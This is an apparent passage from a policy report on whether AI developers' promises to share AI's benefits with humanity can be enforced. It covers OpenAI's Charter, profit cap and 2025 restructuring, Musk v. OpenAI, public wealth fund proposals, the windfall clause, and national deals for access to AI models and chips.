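Finally, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and details would be worked out case by case. This is the most specific of the three promises, but OpenAI would be the judge of the other project's values and chances. Keeping the promise would also do little for recipients directly, because two leading projects would become one.

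### How the profit cap worked

By 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, wanted billions of dollars for computing, but a nonprofit cannot sell shares. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit and anything beyond it would belong to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

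As TechCrunch worked out at the time, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. The table continues that example.

| Total return on $10 million | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

This promise was far more exact than anything in the Charter and resembled a windfall clause on very high profits. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came before their returns. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts and other matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

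But the excess would go to an American nonprofit, which could spend it as it saw fit, and OpenAI kept the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* says that OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor separately. It also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not confirmed. If the reports were right, a cap of 100 times the investment would have risen to about 620 times after ten years, and the investor in the table would have kept $6.2 billion before the nonprofit received anything.

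### The recapitalisation of 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. New share sales have since diluted the Foundation's stake to about 22.5%, worth roughly $190 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

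The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant".

Whether the Foundation got a good deal depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had entitled investors and employees to the first $1 trillion of returns. This figure is invented, and the example ignores the warrant and later dilution.

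| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | Nothing | $208 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these figures, the shares are better up to about $1.35 trillion and worse after that. The warrant would narrow the gap at the highest values, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much. So the change helped the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary, very successful company, but probably hurt it if AI is transformative, which is the case the original promise was about.

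The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Group must give the Foundation the models, research and staff it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A determined board could perhaps use these resources to run a large programme for poorer countries.

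The Foundation's board would have to be determined, though, because it overlaps heavily with the Group's board. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI promised to move one more director off the Group's board within a year.

*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) said that the OpenAI Foundation initially planned to commit $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. Spending started much smaller. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports one round of grants worth $40.5 million and notes that much of the Foundation's wealth exists only on paper. The Foundation now has a programme to help communities "worldwide" benefit from AI, and in September 2026 it announced work on forecasting for smallholder farmers. Poor countries may well gain from this, but no government has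 a right to any of it.

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft came out of the same negotiation with a fixed share of OpenAI and access to its technology through 2032. Humanity's claim, by comparison, does not specify a percentage or a date.

### What the 2026 principles left out

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, sets out five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. OpenAI's mission is still to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". However, the new principles omit both the promise to step aside for a safer project, as Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, and the fiduciary duty to humanity.

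OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, however. It was still on the company's website in June 2026, and the California agreement requires the company to publish it.

| Promise | In the 2026 principles? | Still posted in the Charter? | What has legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI should benefit all of humanity | Yes | Yes | The mission, which the Foundation and the Group share |
| A primary fiduciary duty to humanity | No | Yes | The Foundation directors' duties to its mission and its public beneficiaries |
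| Ceasing to compete with a safer project near AGI | No | Yes | The duty to publish the Charter, and no clear duty to stop |
| Returns above a cap go to the nonprofit | No, abolished in 2025 | It was never there | The Foundation's shares and warrant |

A lawyer could try to enforce the Charter by citing Delaware's attorney general, who listed among OpenAI's commitments that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. But a judge would struggle to enforce a promise that depends on OpenAI's own estimate of a rival's chances of building AGI.

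The new principles are stronger than the Charter in one respect, since Altman writes that democratic processes, "not just" AI labs, should settle key decisions about AI. If OpenAI acted on this, it would share power as well as benefits, but Altman proposes no procedure and does not say whose democracy would decide.

Altman leaves much of the work of sharing wealth to others. He says that for prosperity to reach everyone, "our governments may need to consider new economic models", and companies must build enough infrastructure to make AI cheap. That may be realistic, since a company cannot run a welfare state. But a new economic model would do little for Kenya, whose government can hardly tax income earned in California.

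The principle of adaptability makes it risky to plan around the other four. OpenAI expects to revise its positions and promises to be open about when, how and why. Altman's example is a period in which OpenAI might have to give up some empowerment for more resilience, which could mean restricting what users can do with its models. There may be good safety reasons for such restrictions, but a country that had rebuilt its hospitals around the models would still lose the use of them.

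### Who can enforce a duty to humanity

Members of the public generally cannot sue an American charity for neglecting its purpose. Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, which for OpenAI means those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Delaware's attorney general is elected by a state of about one million people but, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

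The two attorneys general did make a difference. OpenAI had originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After they objected, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and a year of review produced further concessions:

- On safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
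- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission or a change of control.
- A San Francisco court will settle disputes over the California agreement, which ends only if both sides consent in writing.

Both offices also reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

These constraints go far beyond anything a government accepted in a summit declaration, but they mostly concern safety. The mission-only rule does not apply when the Group's directors decide what to charge in Malawi or whether to give away part of the profits, so they can weigh shareholders' returns. The Foundation also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board can decide to give them up. California would get three weeks' notice before that happened and would have to persuade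 a judge to block it.

It is also unclear whose interests these officials would defend. The California agreement refers repeatedly to the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state. If sharing more with Koreans meant fewer jobs in San Francisco, California's voters would probably not want their attorney general to insist on it.

Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against its mission if they own 2% of the company, or $2 million of its shares if it is listed on an exchange. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not settled on a date. After a listing, even a small foreign wealth fund could afford enough shares to sue. It would still have a weak case, because courts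 rarely overrule directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024 to enforce the original promise as a donor. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

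WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that a win for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm, had wanted to control it, and was now attacking a competitor to his own AI company. They also argued that his donations came without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

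After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury rejected the claims on 18 May 2026 in under two hours. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she accepted it and dismissed the case. Fortune (2026) reports that the claims failed because Musk had missed a three-year time limit, and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The cut-off for the first claim was 5 August 2021, and The American Bazaar gives slightly later dates for the other two.

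Musk called the verdict a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). The trial judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. No appeal ruling had appeared by early December.

The case therefore settled very little about what OpenAI owes humanity. It does show that a time limit of a few years is badly suited to a promise about the distant future. OpenAI changed its structure in 2019, and the harm to those who were supposed to benefit might not be visible until the 2030s. Anyone with a right to sue has to do so soon after the structure changes, before knowing whether the change will harm them.

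### The case for changing the terms

OpenAI's main defence is that a traditional nonprofit could not have raised enough money to build advanced AI, an argument it made at trial (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The argument is strong because, if OpenAI had kept its original form and fallen far behind, its promises would have bound a laboratory with little to share, while companies that had promised less took the lead.

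Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, adds that the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, the Foundation would have received nothing until investors had made enormous profits. Because it now owns shares, it gains from any rise in OpenAI's value and can already sell some of them to pay for medical research. Money that arrives sooner could be worth more, particularly to people who are ill.

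Critics doubt that the nonprofit will act independently. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of Californian nonprofits, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

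The OpenAI nonprofit board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is the nearest thing to a counterexample, but its outcome supports the critics. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving. The board had full legal power to dismiss him, but it lost because the staff and Microsoft could take away what made the company valuable.

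Bargaining power explains much of this history. Investors got the profit caps removed because they could refuse to put in money, and the attorneys general got the nonprofit's control preserved because they could object to the restructuring. Foreign governments had nothing that OpenAI needed for either deal and took no part in them. OpenAI did need the capital, but it will need more, and the intended recipients of the gains have no part in the next negotiation either.

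### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It gave the trust special shares with the right to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority.

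The trust is more independent than OpenAI's Foundation in that its trustees do not also run the company. But as Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent. The trust also has votes but no claim on profits, so it could press Anthropic to share its gains but would have none of its own to distribute.

The money would have to come from individuals. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If the founders together owned 10% of Anthropic (a hypothetical figure), 80% of their holding would be worth about $77 billion at the company's mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion. This could do a great deal of good, but the founders choose the causes, and a foreign government cannot hold them to the pledge.

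Google DeepMind has promised less. It has a mission statement about benefiting everyone, but it is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no nonprofit or trust overseeing it. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google turned them down in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Google also revised its AI principles in February 2025, dropping a 2018 list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons.

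Yet DeepMind may have shared more of practical value than either of the others. It has put the predicted structures of more than 200 million proteins online, free for researchers anywhere. As with Volvo's seat belt, the company could give this invention away without losing its main business. But it released the next version of the software, AlphaFold 3, for non-commercial use only.

### A wealth fund for Americans

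Since April 2026, the most concrete discussion of sharing AI's gains has been about a public wealth fund, which would hold shares in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI proposed one in a policy paper that month, suggesting that the returns could go to American households. Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that President Trump spoke in June of giving pieces of the companies "to the American public". By then, OpenAI had been discussing the idea with the White House for more than a year.

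In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of its shares. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, values the stake at $42.6 billion and adds that the government might seek 5% of other developers too. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports a range of 1% to 5%. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would make the companies it covers transfer half their shares to a national fund. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, reports that the fund would be worth $7 trillion.

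| Proposal | Value | Per American | Per person if the whole world shared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | About $125 | About $5 |
| Half of the companies covered by Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | About $20,000 | About $850 |

These are one-off values of shares, so the yearly payments would be far smaller unless the companies grew a great deal.

None of these plans for a public stake in AI companies has been carried out yet. In June, Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for such a transfer, and OpenAI's offer may need an act of Congress. In August, the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Commentators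 were still proposing new designs by October. For example, Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, suggested accounts that would give American adults a stake in technology stocks.

The companies may be acting partly out of self-interest. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A government that owns part of a company loses money when it restrains that company.

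The same reasoning should worry other countries, because every one of these plans names Americans as the beneficiaries. If American households received a dividend from OpenAI's profits, they would gain when OpenAI charged British and Japanese customers more, and lose when it gave something away abroad. Sanders's bill would also give the government votes and board seats, which the government could use to stop the companies from sharing gains abroad even if their managers wanted to.

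A fund could also dilute the stake of the OpenAI Foundation, a charity and the only shareholder with a duty to humanity. If OpenAI issued new shares to give the government its 5%, the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.5% to about 21.4%, moving roughly $9.6 billion of value from the Foundation to a fund for Americans.

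## The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a developer's advance commitment to give away a share of its profits above an extremely high threshold. The money could go to people everywhere, whereas the wealth funds under discussion in Washington would pay Americans. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea at the University of Oxford in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), with some funding from OpenAI.

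The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his version, a company's shareholders would keep annual profits up to, say, a trillion dollars, and the company would divide anything above that evenly among all of humanity. Bostrom suggested that states could similarly promise to share any output above, say, 90% of the world's total. A country that produced 99% would then owe the world 9% of all output, though no court could make it pay. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on private companies, which are at least subject to courts.

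### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues treat a company's profits as a windfall once they reach around 1% of gross world product in a year, before income tax. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profits within its band. The table applies the schedule to the IMF's projected gross world product of $126 trillion for 2026.

| Profits as a share of world product | In dollars | Rate | Owed on profits of $500 billion | Owed on profits of $2.52 trillion |
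|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% | $3.7 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% | Nothing | $252 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | | | $3.7 billion (0.7% of profits) | $263 billion (10% of profits) |

O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% band. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything, and Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world product. Apple reported pre-tax profits of about $133 billion for its 2025 financial year. That is just over the first threshold in the table, so it would owe less than $100 million. It would have to earn more than nine times as much to reach the 20% band.

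The larger payment in the table, $263 billion, is about 50% more than all the official aid rich countries gave in 2025. Divided evenly among the world's people, it comes to about $32 each, or roughly $1.7 billion for South Korea, which would hardly matter to an economy that large. A middle power would gain much from this schedule only if one company's profits became far larger still.

The schedule also raises much less if several companies share the profits. One company earning 9% of world product would owe about $2 trillion, but ten companies earning 0.9% each would owe about $100 billion in total. The thresholds rise with the world economy, so if AI made the economy ten times larger, a company could earn $12.6 trillion before the 20% rate applied.

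### Why a company might sign

The main argument for signing is that the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year under the schedule. But after discounting the future at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the cost of the promise at about $650 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave $447 million in that year alone.

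In return, the company might find it easier to recruit staff, please customers and avoid hostile laws. Fear of criticism and nationalisation led Union Minière to offer to share a windfall in 1946. It had made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb, and it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor refused, to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

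Signing early also means signing before anyone knows who will win. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be much less willing to sign. The leading developers may already have such a prospect. If the company in the example had a 20% chance of the same profits, starting in ten years, the same calculation would put the cost of the promise at about $340 billion. That is more than 500 times the earlier figure and equal to 40% of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation.

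### The contract

A developer would sign a contract with a distributor, a separate body that receives the money and hands it out. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three kinds:

- a fund whose experts pay for whatever does the most good
- a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary
- a fund that applies AI to the UN's development goals

The choice matters to middle powers because experts looking for the most good per dollar would spend mainly in the poorest countries, while the trust would pay Koreans and Kenyans the same. The report suggests that an expert fund could guarantee every country a set amount, since people in richer countries might object to getting nothing.

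O'Keefe and colleagues think Delaware law allows directors to promise away billions despite their duty to the company. Delaware courts let directors make reasonable donations, and the courts use the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. A windfall payment could exceed that limit, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compare the clause to share options, such as those Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. The options later proved to be worth more than $5.3 billion, but the grant was reasonable when Facebook made it. This argument is weaker for a company that already has a good chance of a windfall.

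Shareholders who objected would normally have three years from the signing to sue, so they would be too late by the time the windfall arrived. The limit would therefore protect the recipients, although one of the same length defeated Musk's case against OpenAI.

If the developer did not pay, the distributor could sue, but a foreign government could not unless the contract named it as a party. Members of the public might be able to sue the trustees of a global trust for mismanagement, but few people would go to court over $32. The report therefore suggests giving an outside body the right to monitor the distributor and sue its managers.

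### Effects on a race

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask whether competing AI companies would want to join. They add the clause to an existing model of an AI race. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. A number called enmity measures how much companies mind losing. If enmity is 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

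When companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

Suppose all the companies have promised half the prize to causes that they consider only 20% as bad as a disaster. Losing matters less to them, because half the prize will go to something they mostly like. Their effective enmity falls to about 0.28, safety rises to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls to 28%. The winner's expected payoff also rises, from 0.40 to 0.65, where 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping everything.

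Companies can still benefit from joining if they have to decide before they know who is ahead. In the paper's main example, with two companies, both would gain by pledging the entire prize as long as they considered the donations no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster would fall from about 23% to zero. With more competitors, the race is more dangerous and joining is more attractive. Bova and colleagues also find that companies would rarely want to leave after learning who was ahead, and they conclude that the promise is credible.

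That conclusion applies only during the race. A company that has won has already benefited from its rivals' caution, and paying would bring it nothing more. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, and the model avoids it by assuming the winner pays. The clause in the model also takes effect only if every competitor signs, and in practice those competitors would have to include Chinese companies.

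### Breaking the contract

If a developer earned a windfall and refused to pay, the distributor could sue for a known sum. A breach before the windfall would be harder to remedy, for example if the developer sold its most promising system to a company that had not signed. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law by a law student, points out that a judge would then have to value payments that might never have come due. English courts do value lost chances, but they ignore any that are "remote speculation", so a judge who was sceptical about AI might award almost nothing.

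A developer could profit by breaking its promise to share a windfall. Suppose the promised payments are worth $200 billion, and the developer expects $1 billion in legal costs and a 30% chance of having to pay in full. Breaking the promise would cost $61 billion on average, $139 billion less than keeping it.

The law student suggests stating in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, or letting a panel of experts set the damages. But a court might strike out the statement as a penalty, and the developer would want sceptics on the panel. Promising shares looks better, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over unique shares than to make it keep a promise to pay money. Judges may also be less sceptical about a windfall now than when the author shelved the project in 2023, since investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each.

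*England & Wales & Windfalls*, by the same author, identifies a small risk that Britain's competition authority would treat industry-wide adoption as collusion, which would void the contracts. It advises signatories against publicising the clause loudly or urging rivals to sign. This advice is awkward because good publicity is one of the main reasons to sign, and the clause in Bova and colleagues' model requires every competitor to join.

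### Loopholes

O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the obvious ways a developer might try to avoid paying. A developer could not avoid the obligation by moving profits to a subsidiary if the clause covered the whole corporate group. It could not legally pay the money out as dividends first, because a company must allow for its debts before it pays shareholders. Selling the AI business would not help either, since the sale price would count as profit.

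The law student countered that shareholders could make the developer sell the business in exchange for shares in the buyer and then distribute those shares to them. If the buyer had acted in good faith, an English court would probably not reverse the deal.

Investors may prefer companies that have not signed the clause, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that new shares could have first claim on windfall profits. But a company could then weaken the clause by continuing to issue such shares. If the clause took half of the profits belonging to the original shares, and those shares shrank to 1% of the company, the clause would take only 0.5% of all profits.

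The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubts that anyone could close every gap in the clause. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2020), he notes that a company with $11 trillion in profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the clause for one year. The people who drafted it might have had $10 million, a millionth as much. Leike suspects no court case has ever involved a ratio far above 1,000 to one between the two sides' spending. One reader replied that extra money makes less and less difference in court, because once both sides have good lawyers the result depends on the judge and the evidence. That is probably true of a trial, but a company could also spend the money on getting the law changed.

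### Who hands out the money

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) objects that managers might control the donations. Without a clause, a chief executive who owned 10% of a company would have a claim on 10% of its profits. If the clause took half the profits, the executive would have a claim on only 5% but might also decide how to spend the donated 50%. Rivals who disliked the executive's politics would have more reason to race. In Bova and colleagues' model, these rivals would consider the donations nearly as bad as a disaster, and the clause would do little for safety.

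Defenders reply that the distributors in the original report are separate from the company. The critic answers that managers would heavily influence how a company set up its distributor, and proposes naming the beneficiaries in advance. Naming them would also suit middle powers, because a government with a stated percentage would know what it was owed and have a reason to sue for it.

### Beyond the reach of a court

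O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It might bribe or threaten judges, or use its own AI to defeat any lawsuit. They suggest giving the distributor shares in the company and access to the same AI, and paying its legal fees. These measures would make a lawsuit fairer, but they all depend on the company still obeying the courts, so they do not solve the power shift problem.

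Even if the company wants to pay, its own government could forbid payments abroad or tax the windfall first. Suppose the government taxed top profits at 60% and allowed no deduction for donations. A company in the clause's 50% band would then owe $1.10 on every extra dollar it earned. Applying the clause to profits after tax would fix this, but the government would then get 60 cents of that dollar and foreigners 20. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, but not a poorly designed national one, though a private contract cannot stop a government from imposing such a tax.

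### Newer proposals

No leading developer has publicly adopted a windfall clause of this kind. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's profit cap, which the company abolished in 2025. Newer proposals rely more on governments, which can compel a company to pay. Public wealth funds are the best-known example.

In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti proposes keeping the clause but adding a payment that starts immediately. Data centres with more than 25 megawatts of AI chips would pay a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity. At $3, a one-gigawatt site running all year would pay about $26 million. The fee would be hard to dodge, because the electricity meter stays in place when the companies using the building change. It would also create a working fund before anyone had a windfall to protect. But most of the meters are in the United States, so other countries would depend on Americans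 to pass the money on.

Vincent (2026) proposes a tax on AI companies to pay for a "data dividend", on the presumption that they profit from data the public created. A company could avoid the tax by showing which data gave its models their abilities. People around the world created that data, but the revenue would go first to the government that collected the tax.

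## Agreements that give countries access to AI models and chips

No leading developer has signed a windfall clause, but many governments have signed agreements to use American models and chips. Unlike the summit declarations, some of these agreements provide things people can use now. Whether a country can count on this access later depends on whether it bought the access, received it as a gift or is entitled to it.

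In a sale, the recipient pays, and the supplier keeps delivering as long as selling to the recipient is its best use of the goods. In a gift, the supplier bears the cost and can stop at any time. An entitlement is a right to delivery that the recipient can enforce, either in court or by withholding something the supplier needs. A sale can also be an entitlement, as in a ten-year supply contract, but a monthly subscription entitles the customer to very little.

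### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, with a first goal of ten projects (OpenAI 2025). It offered to help partner countries build data centres, to adapt ChatGPT for their citizens, and to put money into a start-up fund alongside local investors. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank, and thus in "continued US-led AI leadership". Partners would therefore help pay for a US lead in AI, and that lead may later mean the United States no longer needs them.

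The programme now covers much more than data centres. In January 2026 George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs it, announced new work on education, health, cybersecurity and disaster response. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) lists Estonia, Jordan, Kazakhstan and Trinidad and Tobago among the first education partners. By November 2026 Chile and ten other countries, including South Korea, the UK, Australia and Germany, had signed up to the main programme, according to *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (Grupo de Diarios América, 2026).

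These agreements usually take the form of a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do and normally binds neither. In Britain's memorandum with OpenAI, the two agree to "explore adoption" of AI in public services and business, according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI and U.K. Government Partner to Accelerate AI Innovation*. A memorandum can still come with a substantial financial commitment, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* puts OpenAI's commitment to Singapore at more than S$300 million.

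**The United Arab Emirates.** OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the first partnership, which includes a one-gigawatt cluster of chips in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. OpenAI and its partners (Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42) worked closely with the American government on the agreement, which combines a sale with an investment. The Emirates get a large data centre on their own soil, but they still need American permission for the chips and OpenAI's consent to run its models.

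**Chile.** Chile's agreement of 17 November 2026, a three-page memorandum, is far smaller. OpenAI and the science ministry will explore using ChatGPT and other tools in government, train civil servants and help start-ups. OpenAI's staff will join monthly working meetings at the ministry. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the details, including what each side provides, will come later. The memorandum commits neither side to any investment, minimum purchase or infrastructure in Chile.

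El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reports that the first stage of Chile's agreement with OpenAI is free, but public bodies will pay for any specific projects they want. So Chile has accepted a small gift that may lead to sales, and it has no right to either the gift or the paid projects.

Supporters expect simpler paperwork and better public services, which would be worth having even if the arrangement lasted only a few years. Critics worry about dependence. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates asked whether Chile wanted to rely on OpenAI in particular. The memorandum does not give OpenAI access to state databases, but the researcher Claudia López warned in Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information with one provider. Chile could easily leave the arrangement today. Leaving would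 be much harder after ten years of building public services around OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could charge more as a result.

### The American export programme

The American government also promotes these deals. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which the government now calls the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). The program's purpose, according to the order, is to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

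American companies form groups and propose packages that cover everything from chips and data to models, security and applications. The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026), and in November it named the first 33 groups. American officials will offer foreign governments a "menu" of these groups' packages. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the full package, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

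The benefits of selection go to the seller: faster review of export licences, diplomatic help and priority referrals for federal loans. But the seller has no right to them. Officials provide this help when they think it serves American interests, and selection doesn't guarantee financing, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026). A foreign buyer may well get a better offer because of the programme, but the programme doesn't entitle it to be supplied.

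Governments can negotiate larger arrangements directly. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. According to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Qatar must meet rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and American officials will monitor compliance continuously.

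Qatar has gained permission to buy chips. The announcement gives a maximum and a final year, which makes it much more precise than Chile's memorandum, but it mentions no minimum and no remedy if the licences come late.

### What the supplier can take back

Forms of access differ greatly in how easily a supplier can withdraw them. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

| Form of access | How the supplier could end it | What the recipient would still have |
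|---|---|---|
| A model used online | Close the accounts | Its own data and its staff's skills |
| A model that the supplier runs in the recipient's country | Shut the model down or stop updating it | A building, a power supply and perhaps the chips |
| Chips that the recipient owns | Refuse replacements, repairs and new software | Working chips, and any models it is free to run on them |
| Downloaded model weights | It cannot, though it can withhold the next version | The model, for as long as the recipient has chips to run it |

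Governments may overrate the second form. OpenAI says that data centres in partner countries will support "the sovereignty of a country's data", and local storage does give a government more control over who can read its records. But if OpenAI or another American company runs the model, that company can also shut it off, and a US official could order it to do so. The host country could threaten the data centre in return, which gives it leverage but no right to the model.

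Chips inside a country's borders are a much more secure asset. They lose their value gradually, as everyone else buys better ones. Suppose a country owns 1% of the world's AI compute when its supplier cuts it off, and the world's total triples every year. Even if the country kept all its chips, its share would fall to about 0.33% after one year and 0.11% after two. Those chips would still be enough to support hospitals and tax offices, but not to keep the country competitive in AI research.

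### Open weights

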